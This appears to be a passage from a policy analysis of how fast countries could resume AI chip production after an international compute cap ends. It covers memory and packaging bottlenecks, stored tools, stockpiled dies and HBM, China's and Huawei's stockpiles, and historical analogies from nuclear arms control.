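An invented country shows how these stages combine. Its plants process 50,000 advanced logic wafers a month, all for phones, PCs and servers. When the cap ends, the government reserves 20,000 of these wafers a month for an old chip design similar to the H100, with one 800 mm² die and five memory stacks.

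A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a round wafer, where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of a die:

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the result is 88 − 24 = 64 dies.

Large dies also have lower yields, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without defects is e^(−*AD*). A plant with 0.1 defects per square centimetre would therefore make about 90% of its 1 cm² phone dies without defects, but only 45% of its 8 cm² AI dies. Designers recover some of the faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the example uses a yield of 60%, which is within Epoch AI's range. Each wafer then provides about 38 usable dies.

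If a memory wafer holds 550 dies and 65% of them end up in working stacks of eight, each wafer yields about 45 stacks. The country has kept enough stacking equipment for 10,000 wafers a month and enough packaging lines for 4,000 wafers a month, each with room for 27 chips.

| Stage | Wafers a month | Parts a month | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 20,000 | 768,000 dies | 768,000 chips |
| Memory | 10,000 | 447,000 stacks | 89,000 chips |
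| Packaging | 4,000 | 108,000 places | 108,000 chips |

Memory supply limits how many chips the country can make. If 95% of the packages work, it makes about 85,000 chips a month, or about a million a year. An estimate based only on the reserved logic wafers would be about nine times as high, or roughly two-thirds of the world's 2025 output in H100-equivalents. The government needs only about 2,300 of those wafers a month, far fewer than it has reserved. That is less than 5% of the country's logic output, so phone and PC makers would hardly be affected. Even if the die yield were 45% instead of 60%, the government would need only about 3,100 wafers a month to make the same number of chips.

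For a converted country, the amount of memory-stacking and packaging equipment that survived the cap is more informative than the number of advanced fabs. A government short of HBM could also use more of its idle logic capacity by building processors with ordinary graphics memory, but this memory is slower and would make them less useful for large AI models.

### Chips that survive the cap

New production may matter little in the first months, because a country may still have most of the chips it owned under the cap. The MIRI draft leaves them in monitored data centres, where they can run existing AI services. In the example country, which has 10 million H100-equivalents and plants that make 2 million a year, six months of production adds 10% to the total. Doubling output on the first day would raise that to 20%. A country whose plants had been converted would probably add nothing in that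 time.

The government could increase the computing power available for training much faster by reassigning chips. Even without a cap, the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and most of the rest does other work. Some chips might need new cabling first if the cap had restricted how they were connected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, such as groups of 128 with fast internal links and very slow external ones, so that they can run models but cannot efficiently train large ones together. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Removing the limits should not take long.

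Other controls could make the surviving chips unusable. MIRI mentions remote kill switches and locks that stop a chip unless several countries keep renewing its licence. Under Plan A, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. A state that left such an agreement might lose the use of its existing chips that day, so new production would matter much sooner.

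Plan A lets countries keep some chips in "cold storage", out of their rival's reach, in amounts that match what they owned before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would have a reserve about ten times the size of China's, but only about twice China's total computing power in 2040. If each side destroyed the other's data centres, China would therefore have more reason to start a crash production programme.

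The reserve would still be tiny beside what surviving factories could make. On Forethought's growth figures, the world's plants in 2033 would need less than five days to produce as much computing power as the whole pre-deal stock. By 2040 they would need only two to four hours. Forethought therefore argues that destroying data centres would achieve little unless the chip plants and the robots that could rebuild them were destroyed too. It doubts that any government would do this, because it would wreck most of the physical economy.

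The longer a production ban lasts, the more new output matters. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a country that starts with 10 million and makes no more will have 4 million after three years. Owners would probably keep their chips running longer than usual, but not indefinitely. Under Krueger's proposal, the declared stock would be gone from the start, so a state that broke out would have only the chips it had hidden and those it could make.

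### The case for each design

MIRI allows production to continue because current AI is useful, and because permission to own and make chips gives countries a reason to join. MIRI acknowledges that a country with chips and plants could break out quickly, and relies on inspection and the threat of force to prevent this. The annual production limit also helps, but only if it limits the plants' capacity as well as their output. A country with a plant that makes 3 million chips a year but could make 14 million could still break out quickly.

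Plan A's supporters expect a slow, restrictive agreement to fall apart. Astral Codex Ten cites the history of arms control, including New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. More computing power would also let developers improve AI by building larger models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought agrees that this is probably safer than relying on new algorithms. But in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the planners estimates a roughly 50% chance that Plan A's own deal dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040.

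That is a high probability for a plan that leaves so much capacity in place. Forethought worries about a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes such a process about five times faster, so after a collapse in 2033 it would run 25 times faster than without the build-up, and after a collapse in 2040 about 600 times faster. Forethought would rather begin by banning new chip plants and data centres. Governments could lift that ban later if it proved too strict, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable plants they had already allowed.

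Krueger's proposal would give other countries the most time to react to a breakout. It would also need less intrusive monitoring, since inspectors would not have to work out what millions of chips were computing. But a hidden cluster of, say, 100,000 chips would be worth far more in a world with few others. Governments would also have to close some of the most valuable companies on earth.

They would also lose a lot of ordinary electronics. If AI uses 12% of advanced logic wafers, closing the plants removes about seven wafers of other products for every wafer of AI chips. Krueger answers that consumers could live with the chips of a decade ago. That may be true of the quality of phones and laptops, but the older plants that make such chips already have customers and could not quickly replace the lost volume, so the shortage could last for years.

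A ban on AI chips alone would avoid most of this damage. MIRI notes that inspectors can easily tell today's AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would also leave consumer electronics alone unless production were heading for about twice its current level. By the article's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

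Governments could go further and remove the equipment for HBM stacking and CoWoS packaging while leaving the logic and DRAM plants open. Phone and PC production would continue almost unchanged. A state that later wanted AI chips would wait more than a year for its first ones, rather than six to ten months, but not the decade or more that MIRI expects after a complete shutdown.

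## Preparing before the cap ends: early orders, stored tools and empty plants

ChatGPT surprised the chip industry, and chipmakers ordered more tools only after demand for chips exceeded what they could make. TSMC bought extra CoWoS machines in 2023 and expected to start using them in the first half of 2024, as AleksandarK wrote in *TSMC Ramps Up CoWoS Advanced Packaging Production*. In September 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said that demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled and that capacity would need about a year and a half to catch up, according to TrendForce. His estimate was too optimistic. The shortage eased in 2025, but packaging supply was still tight in July 2026, according to Chen.

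TSMC was lucky to have a building ready when orders surged. It had started work on a large packaging plant at Zhunan in 2020 and opened it in June 2023. It was also adding tools at its Taichung plant. But TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) cited industry estimates that capacity was still more than 20% short of demand.

We can roughly estimate how much the surprise limited supply by moving TSMC's growth a year earlier. If TSMC had foreseen the demand and ordered everything 12 months sooner, the 2.6-fold growth in CoWoS capacity that took place in 2024 would have been complete by the end of 2023. Its growth rate after that could have been the same.

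The industry was better prepared by 2026. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that TSMC gave its suppliers a forecast at the start of 2026 of the tools it would need for all of 2027, and that its builders were working around the clock on almost every new plant. Even so, TSMC underestimated demand again. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s 20-Fab Buildout Fall Short as AI Chip Demand Doubles Equipment Orders* (2026), C.C. Wei said in September that estimates of tool purchases had nearly doubled within two quarters. A state that prepares for the end of a cap would therefore have a large advantage over the industry of 2023, but a smaller one over the industry of 2026.

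### Notice periods and fixed end dates

How early a government can start preparing depends partly on how the treaty ends. Finke warns that if a treaty has a fixed end date, AI developers who expect no renewal could spend the last years getting ready. Members might then have to tighten the limits, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Chipmakers could prepare too, and they have more to gain because plants take so long to build.

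Finke still recommends a fixed first period of five years, during which a new international organisation would work out when the limits could safely be relaxed. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions for relaxing them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Every government would therefore know the earliest likely end date from the first day. If a packaging plant takes two years to build, a government could start building one at the end of the third year and finish it as the five years ended. If members then extended the treaty, the plant would stand idle for two years.

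A member could also leave early by giving notice. The four months' notice that Finke proposes is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The first US–Soviet START treaty required six months, New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. A notice period limits how much a departing state can surprise the others, but that state can start preparing as soon as its leaders privately decide to leave.

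The four-month notice period is also shorter than the wait for a packaging tool. If the other members start preparing only when they receive the notice, their first new tools will arrive after the cap has ended. A longer notice period would narrow this gap, provided the departing state respected it. North Korea gave the required three months' notice of leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. When it withdrew in 2003, it argued that it owed only the one remaining day of notice.

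Whether a government could legally prepare would depend on what the cap covers. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, a country could describe an empty building as a future phone-chip plant and import tools for it freely. Large preparations would be hard to hide, however. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) reports that five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan sell 80–85% of the world's chipmaking tools. Their sales records would therefore reveal most large purchases, although it would be harder to establish what the tools were for.

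### What a stored tool or an empty plant saves

Building a new plant starts with site work and a shell. Builders then fit out the clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers, and connect power, gases, chemicals and very pure water. Tools arrive in crates, and engineers position, connect and check each one. The plant can begin volume output only after qualification, and its first batch still has to pass through every production step.

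The company can order tools while the plant is under construction, so the two waits overlap. In mid-2026 packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC had not finished dividing its orders among toolmakers, and Chen reported fears that this would delay deliveries further. By late October the wait had reached eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Equipment for the vertical wiring in HBM takes 9 to 12 months, including testing.

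Lithography machines take longer to arrive. An EUV machine comes more than a year after it is ordered, and ASML had almost no order slots left for 2027, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML used to need about 22 weeks to build and test each machine and is trying to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at about 65 EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines, the previous generation, and plans to raise both by 30% in 2027.

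The table shows how preparation would affect a new packaging plant. The tool delivery time is eight months, and the other times are rough assumptions that add up to two years, the upper end of TSMC's figure for building such a plant. An "empty plant" here has a finished clean room but no tools.

| Step (months) | Nothing prepared | Stored tools only | Empty plant only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
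| Site work and shell | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean room and utilities | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Further wait for tools | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Installation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qualification | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| First batch of finished packages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 17 | 9 |

Stored tools save no time on their own, because new ones would arrive long before the building was ready. An empty plant alone saves seven months, and having both saves 15. Nine months of work remain in every case, because tools can't be installed or qualified while they are in storage.

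A government could shorten those nine months by installing and qualifying the tools before the cap ended and then leaving the line idle. Restarting might take two months of checks and two months of production. If the cap allowed the government to package server processors on the line in the meantime, it could skip most of the checks. But inspectors could easily recognise a complete CoWoS line, and a treaty that limits production capacity would probably prohibit one.

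Empty plants are also the cheaper part of the preparation. McGuire says tools account for 70–80% of the cost of an advanced fab, so for a $20 billion fab the building would cost perhaps $4–6 billion and the tools $14–16 billion. Intel took a similar approach for commercial reasons in the early 2020s. It built empty plants ahead of demand, because the buildings take the longest and cost the least, and planned to buy tools once it had customers.

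If the cap had a fixed end date, a government could order tools eight months before that date and install them as they arrived, so it would not need to store any. Storing tools is more useful if the cap might end suddenly, or if the government expects foreign suppliers to refuse its orders later.

An advanced logic fab takes longer at every step. A country with nothing prepared would wait 43 months if the building takes 24 months, installation and qualification take six each, and the first chips take another seven to pass through the fab, testing and packaging. The lithography tools, assumed to take 14 months, can arrive during construction, so an empty fab reduces the wait only to 33 months. An empty fab with stored tools reduces it to 19. A large fab might need 15 to 20 EUV machines, roughly a quarter of what ASML can make in a year, so a country could hardly collect a second set without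 others noticing.

These savings have a simple effect on a forecast. If output grows by a factor of *g* a year and preparation brings everything forward by *m* months, output on any later date is higher by a factor of

*g*^(*m*/12)

At the recent commercial growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a 15-month head start from preparation would multiply the output an analyst should expect on a given date by about 3.1, but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. Growth would be much faster in the first year, because several years of construction would come into use within a few months.

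A government gets the head start in finished chips only if it has prepared every scarce stage of production. The example country in the previous section could make about 85,000 chips a month, with memory as the limit. If its government had prepared only a second packaging plant of the same size, output would not rise. If it had prepared only a second set of memory-stacking lines, packaging would limit output to about 103,000. With both, output would double. A government would gain very little if it stored the wrong tools, perhaps because it expected a repeat of the 2023 packaging shortage.

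Delivery times could also be different by the time a cap ends. The figures for 2026 come from a boom, in which chipmakers compete for tools. A long cap on AI chips would leave toolmakers with fewer orders, so they might deliver quickly from spare capacity, or they might have closed the lines that made AI-related equipment. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* reports that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid-era chip shortage, and that it then prepared an expansion it could activate when needed. A government could pay its own toolmakers to prepare this kind of expansion, which would avoid the risk of storing the wrong tools.

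### How stored tools fail

Chipmaking tools need maintenance even in storage. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts. Seals dry out, pumps seize and optical surfaces pick up contamination, so engineers would need to store the tools in clean, dry conditions and run some of them occasionally. They would also need spare parts, and in September 2026 toolmakers themselves were waiting up to 40 months for some critical components (Wang, 2026, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*). If a stored tool lacks one of those components, replacing it could take longer than buying a new tool did.

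A production line uses many kinds of tool in sequence, so small risks add up. If a line needs 40 kinds, and the stored machines of each kind have a 98% chance of working on time, the chance that all 40 do is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Keeping spare machines or stripping some tools to repair others improves these odds, but the country then has less capacity than its inventory suggests.

Many tools also depend on their manufacturers for software and repairs. After the United States prohibited Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, US toolmakers stopped all on-site and remote maintenance there. Dutch and Japanese firms continued, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV lithography machines running without ASML's help. McGuire was arguing for tighter controls on such servicing, and some evidence suggests that Chinese plants are more capable than McGuire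 thinks. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines enough to make 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI.

The memory maker Fujian Jinhua shows what can happen when all this support disappears at once. By late 2018 it had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 wafers a month, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). That October the United States banned exports to the company. Engineers from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left the same day and ASML's left within days, abandoning work on a second line, according to AJOT's article of the same title.

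Jinhua still had its tools, but it was running out of imported materials and expected to stop production by March 2019, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers from its Taiwanese partner, UMC, had gone home. Four years later, Huawei was sending engineers to convert the plant to logic chips and help restart production, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. The plant and its equipment were eventually useful, but Huawei still had to bring in people and refit the lines.

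Jinhua was a young company that had barely begun production, so an experienced chipmaker would probably cope better. A government that planned to store tools could also train its own repair teams and buy spare parts and software licences in advance. This would be much easier if its own companies had made the tools.

Finally, chip designs change while tools sit in storage. A packaging line bought for the H100 may not be able to handle Blackwell's newer form of CoWoS, and bonding machines for eight-layer memory stacks may be too imprecise for taller ones. This matters little to a government that intends to build an old design, but the longer the cap lasts, the further that design falls behind what laboratories have since developed.

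### China's purchases of chipmaking tools

China may already be storing tools, though because of foreign export controls rather than a compute cap. Sales of chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023. They were $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, according to SEAJ (2026), Japan's association of chip equipment makers. China accounted for 42% of the world market in 2024 and 37% in 2025. It was still the largest buyer in the first quarter of 2026, at $11 billion (TelecomLead, *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*, 2026). These totals include some purchases by foreign companies with plants in China.

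The rise was especially steep in lithography, where China's share of ASML's DUV sales went from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that Chinese customers spent $38 billion on machines and servicing from the five main foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

The committee's leaders call this stockpiling. Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, also thought Chinese firms were buying before new export controls took effect, and called the purchases a "buying spree" in *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, ruled out stockpiling in October 2025 because the machines it ships "are actually in a chips factory" (Sterling and Vifflin, 2025, *ASML plays down Chinese tool stockpiling, impact of rare earth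 restrictions*). The company says it had supplied too few machines to China before 2022 and was working through the backlog, as heise's *Lithography systems* reports.

ASML has a commercial reason to deny stockpiling, and the committee has a political reason to allege it. ASML does know where its machines are, because its engineers install and service them, but a machine in a factory can be idle.

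The best evidence of early equipment purchases comes from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In February 2026, its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had bought critical equipment in advance but was still waiting for supporting equipment, so some of what it owned might not become working capacity that year (Pan and Goh, 2026). According to a transcript of the call in 業績會第一現場's *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, SMIC brought forward orders for capacity it already planned to build because deliveries were taking longer. This helped push its 2025 capital spending to $8.1 billion, above its original plan.

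However, SMIC was putting most of its tools to use. It added about 50,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2025, measured in standard 300 mm wafers, and expected to add 40,000 more in 2026. Its plants were 95.7% full, but that figure covers only capacity that is ready to run and excludes tools in crates or on unfinished lines. No public count of those tools exists for SMIC or for China as a whole.

Chinese chipmakers therefore seem to have bought tools early and installed most of them, so an analyst should count most of these tools as part of China's starting capacity. Even a small reserve of stored tools could matter, because tool sales in China came to about $136 billion from 2023 to 2025, and a tenth of that would nearly pay for the tools in a $20 billion fab. However, the stored tools might not form a complete production line, a problem SMIC has encountered.

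Other governments would have trouble telling a working plant from a store of equipment. The House committee notes that US officials need China's permission to inspect a tool after its sale, and that visits can take weeks or months to arrange. Inspectors under a compute cap would need much better access.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran has already stored equipment under an agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal, and later reinstalled it. Its enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the form needed for reactors and bombs. Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching with about half of them. The deal allowed it to enrich with 5,060 of its oldest type, the IR-1, at Natanz. By January 2016, Iran had moved about 13,000 surplus machines into storage under international monitoring, including about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m.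 It could also keep 1,044 IR-1s installed in its underground plant at Fordow, but could not put uranium in them.

These limits, along with one on enriched uranium, raised Iran's estimated breakout time from two or three months to about 12. That estimate held only if the stored machines stayed in storage. An IR-2m enriches four or five times as fast as an IR-1, so the thousand in storage could roughly double Iran's permitted capacity. If Iran had reinstalled them steadily over six months, it would have produced enough material for a bomb in about seven and a half months instead of 12.

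The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in July 2019. Iran announced on 5 November 2019 that it would restart enrichment at Fordow, and was enriching there by 9 November because the machines were already in place. At Natanz, it started enriching with its first underground group of 174 IR-2m machines in November 2020, and by the end of March 2021 it had four groups (696 machines) running and two more on the way. Iran restarted installed machines in days but needed months to bring back stored ones, as in the packaging example.

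By early 2021 US officials estimated that the breakout time had fallen to three to four months. Most of the drop came from Iran's larger stock of enriched uranium rather than from reinstalled centrifuges. In November 2020 the stock was about 12 times the deal's limit, but only one group of IR-2m centrifuges was running underground. By early 2023 the US estimate was about 12 days, after Iran had enriched some uranium to 60% and installed many newly built centrifuges as well as the stored ones.

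Chip tools would be slower to bring back than Iran's centrifuges. Centrifuges are nearly identical, and each group adds output as soon as it runs, whereas a chip plant needs a complete set of very different machines before it can sell anything. Iran also made its own centrifuges and never stopped enriching, so it had spare parts and experienced staff, which a dismantled chip industry might lack. But Iran chose to expand in stages, partly to put pressure on other governments, so the dates of its expansion do not show how fast it could have expanded in an emergency.

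### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume and promised to announce any tests in advance. The Soviet Union resumed first. It announced its decision at the end of August 1961 and began testing again on 1 September.

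The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year, nearly all of them in about nine weeks. One, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest human-made explosion. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July to prepare, and their laboratories had kept working on new designs throughout the moratorium. Other countries had only a couple of days' warning.

The United States managed an underground test in Nevada on 15 September, but only ten tests in all of 1961. It did not resume testing in the atmosphere, where it could try out larger weapons, until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test. Some of that delay was political, because President Kennedy worried about fallout and did not announce his decision until March. The Soviet Union, which had prepared, led by a wide margin for several months, but in 1962 the United States carried out 96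 tests and the Soviet Union 79.

Kennedy concluded that the country should know enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also argued that a free country could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. A chipmaker with an empty plant would have the same problem, because its best engineers would want to work on something else.

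When the United States signed the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests, it promised to keep its laboratories active and to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, with aircraft, instruments and a base at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. It scaled this back in the 1970s. After the United States stopped underground testing as well in 1992, the Clinton administration required only that it be able to resume within two to three years. Officials found it hard to justify the expense year after year when nobody seemed about to break the agreement, and a government that maintained empty chip plants could face the same pressure.

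A test series is much easier to prepare than a chip industry. Scientists can build a few dozen devices by hand and use each one once, while a chip plant has to make thousands of nearly identical products every day. The Soviet laboratories also didn't need foreign suppliers, so they could prepare in secret. A country that imports its lithography machines would have to start preparing earlier, and its suppliers' governments would probably know.

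## Stockpiled memory, dies and materials

Stockpiled parts yield chips sooner than stockpiled tools, because most of the manufacturing is already done. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about six months to take an AI chip from wafer to finished die, and that packaging and assembly take two more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes more than six months to make. A government that had stockpiled both finished dies and HBM could have its first new chips in about two months, provided it also had packaging lines ready to run.

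A plant supplies parts for as long as it runs, while a stockpile is a fixed amount. If stored parts make 250,000 chips, the country's total stays 250,000 higher, but once the parts are used up, its monthly output falls back to what its plants can make.

### How many chips a stockpile makes

The scarcest part sets the number:

chips = packaging yield × the smallest value of (parts in stock ÷ parts per chip)

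Suppose a country has stored 3 million HBM stacks, each of its AI chips needs eight, and 70% of the packages it assembles work. The memory is enough for 375,000 packages, which yield 262,500 working chips. If the country makes 50,000 working chips a month, the memory lasts about five months.

If the chip also needs two processor dies and the country has stored only 500,000, the dies run out after 250,000 packages. The country then gets 175,000 chips in three and a half months and has a million memory stacks left over, so buying more memory would not produce more chips.

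New production can fill such a gap. If the country's fabs still make 40,000 of these dies a month, after a little over six months there will be enough dies for 375,000 packages, and memory will be the limit again. A government should therefore stockpile mainly what it will be slowest to make, which for many countries is HBM.

How long a stockpile of memory stacks lasts depends on how many new stacks the country's plants are making. Each month, the example country from earlier can make 447,000 stacks and package 108,000 chips with five stacks each. If its memory plants are running, it needs only 93,000 stored stacks a month to fill its packaging lines. A stockpile of 3 million would then last 32 months, but would raise output only from 85,000 chips a month to 103,000. If the memory plants haven't delivered any stacks yet, the same stockpile would last five and a half months.

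Packaging yield matters more than usual because the country cannot replace the dies and memory ruined in packaging. In the first example, a yield of 90% instead of 70% would give 75,000 more chips from the same stockpile. A packaging line that has stood idle for years would probably start with poor yields, so its engineers would benefit from practising first on rejected dies and faulty memory stacks.

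### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei has already relied on a stockpile of this kind. The United States restricts the company from receiving goods made with American technology, including TSMC's chips. But according to Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, TSMC made nearly three million dies to a design ordered by another Chinese company, Sophgo, and they probably ended up with Huawei (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2025). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of more than 2.9 million. Huawei could use the dies in either of its main AI chips, the Ascend 910B, which needs one, or the 910C, which needs two. Epoch AI estimates that the dies cost roughly $500 million, or about $170 each.

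AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that the stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mostly from Samsung and to a lesser extent from SK Hynix. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung rushed 7 million stacks to China that month, bringing its direct sales there to 11.4 million. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million.

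Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses, so a month's notice can be enough to stockpile memory for a year of chip production. But conditions were unusually good for the buyers. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers and wanted other customers, and the controls had been widely expected for months.

Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks would support 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes that every package works and every stack goes into a 910C. Epoch AI more cautiously assumes that Huawei got 80% of the memory and that 80% of its packages worked. Its estimate follows, converted here from gigabytes to stacks.

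| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese purchases by the end of 2024 | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used by the end of 2025 (300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs) | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remainder would make another 280,000 910Cs, but this estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to about 410,000 if Huawei got 90% of the memory instead of 80%, and falls to about 150,000 if only 70% of packages worked. An outsider who knows the purchases fairly well can therefore still have little idea of how much is left two years later.

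That helps explain the disagreement over when the stock ran out. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected China to exhaust its foreign HBM by the end of the year and the TSMC dies by about mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the memory runs out during 2026. It also estimates that smuggled HBM replaced some of the stock in 2025, leaving enough for a further 150,000 chips, or 430,000 in all. It infers the smuggling from jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative.

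Market prices are consistent with a shortage in 2026 but don't show when it began. The price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 by September, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Chinese buyers were paying several times the foreign price for grey-market HBM. But HBM was scarce worldwide, so prices might have risen even if Huawei still had a large stockpile.

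### Conflicting counts of Huawei's output

Estimates of how many chips Huawei made from these parts differ by a factor of four. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, which is between the other estimates.

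The higher figures fit the known purchases better. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Together with their 2025 figure, that output would have needed around 2 million dies, or 2.5 million allowing for 20% packaging losses. The TSMC dies alone could have met that need. Kessler's number would make sense if it covered only chips with Chinese-made dies, but that is a guess. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives a high total, about 1.25 million Ascends since the start of 2024, but it uses Epoch AI's data, so it adds little independent support.

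Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 chips to about 300,000 in 2026, once the foreign memory ran out and it had only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. About 750,000 of these would be a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and mainly suits the first stage of answering a user, when the AI model processes the request.

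The feared drop is still visible among chips with HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 430,000 910Cs from the old stock and 80,000 newer chips with smuggled memory, but only 240,000 with Chinese HBM. The last figure may be too high. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that CXMT planned to begin making a more advanced HBM only around the end of 2026, with 20–30% of its chips working. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume that November. Without stored and smuggled memory, Huawei's output of HBM chips would have fallen by at least 70%. Patel and colleagues were roughly right about the memory but did not expect Huawei to sell so many chips without HBM.

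### What keeps and what spoils

Finished parts last much longer in storage than the materials used to make them. The storage lives below are rough figures for the chip industry in general. The figure for HBM is the least certain, because chipmakers normally use HBM stacks within months.

| Item | Rough storage life | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Ten years or more in dry nitrogen | Metal contacts oxidise |
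| HBM stacks | Several years, with care | Contacts oxidise, moisture gets in |
| Package substrates | One to two years | They absorb moisture and warp |
| Photoresists | Three to twelve months, chilled | The ingredients react or settle |
| Neon | Indefinite in sealed cylinders | Very little |
| Liquid helium | Weeks | It boils off |
| Metal and ceramic spare parts | Many years | Surfaces pick up contamination |
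| Rubber seals and lubricants | A few years | They harden or break down |

Substrates are the boards on which a chip's silicon sits. Engineers can often make old ones usable by baking out the moisture, though some will be too warped. Substrates are cheap compared with HBM, but a package can't be finished without both.

Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography machines expose, are harder to store. A plant that uses resist every week can keep a six-month reserve by using the oldest bottles first and replacing them. A country whose fabs have stayed busy with phone chips could therefore hold reserves of almost everything. If a country's fabs closed five years ago, it would have to keep throwing out unused resist and buying more, or keep a small resist factory running.

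A state that wanted a quick burst of AI chips would stockpile dies, HBM and substrates. Stocks of photoresists and gases would matter later, when the fabs restart, and mainly if foreign suppliers refuse to sell.

The treaty's terms may determine which of these stockpiles a government can keep. The inspections in MIRI's draft treaty would make it hard to stockpile new dies. A cap that counted only finished chips would not cover dies or memory.

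### How far stored parts fall behind

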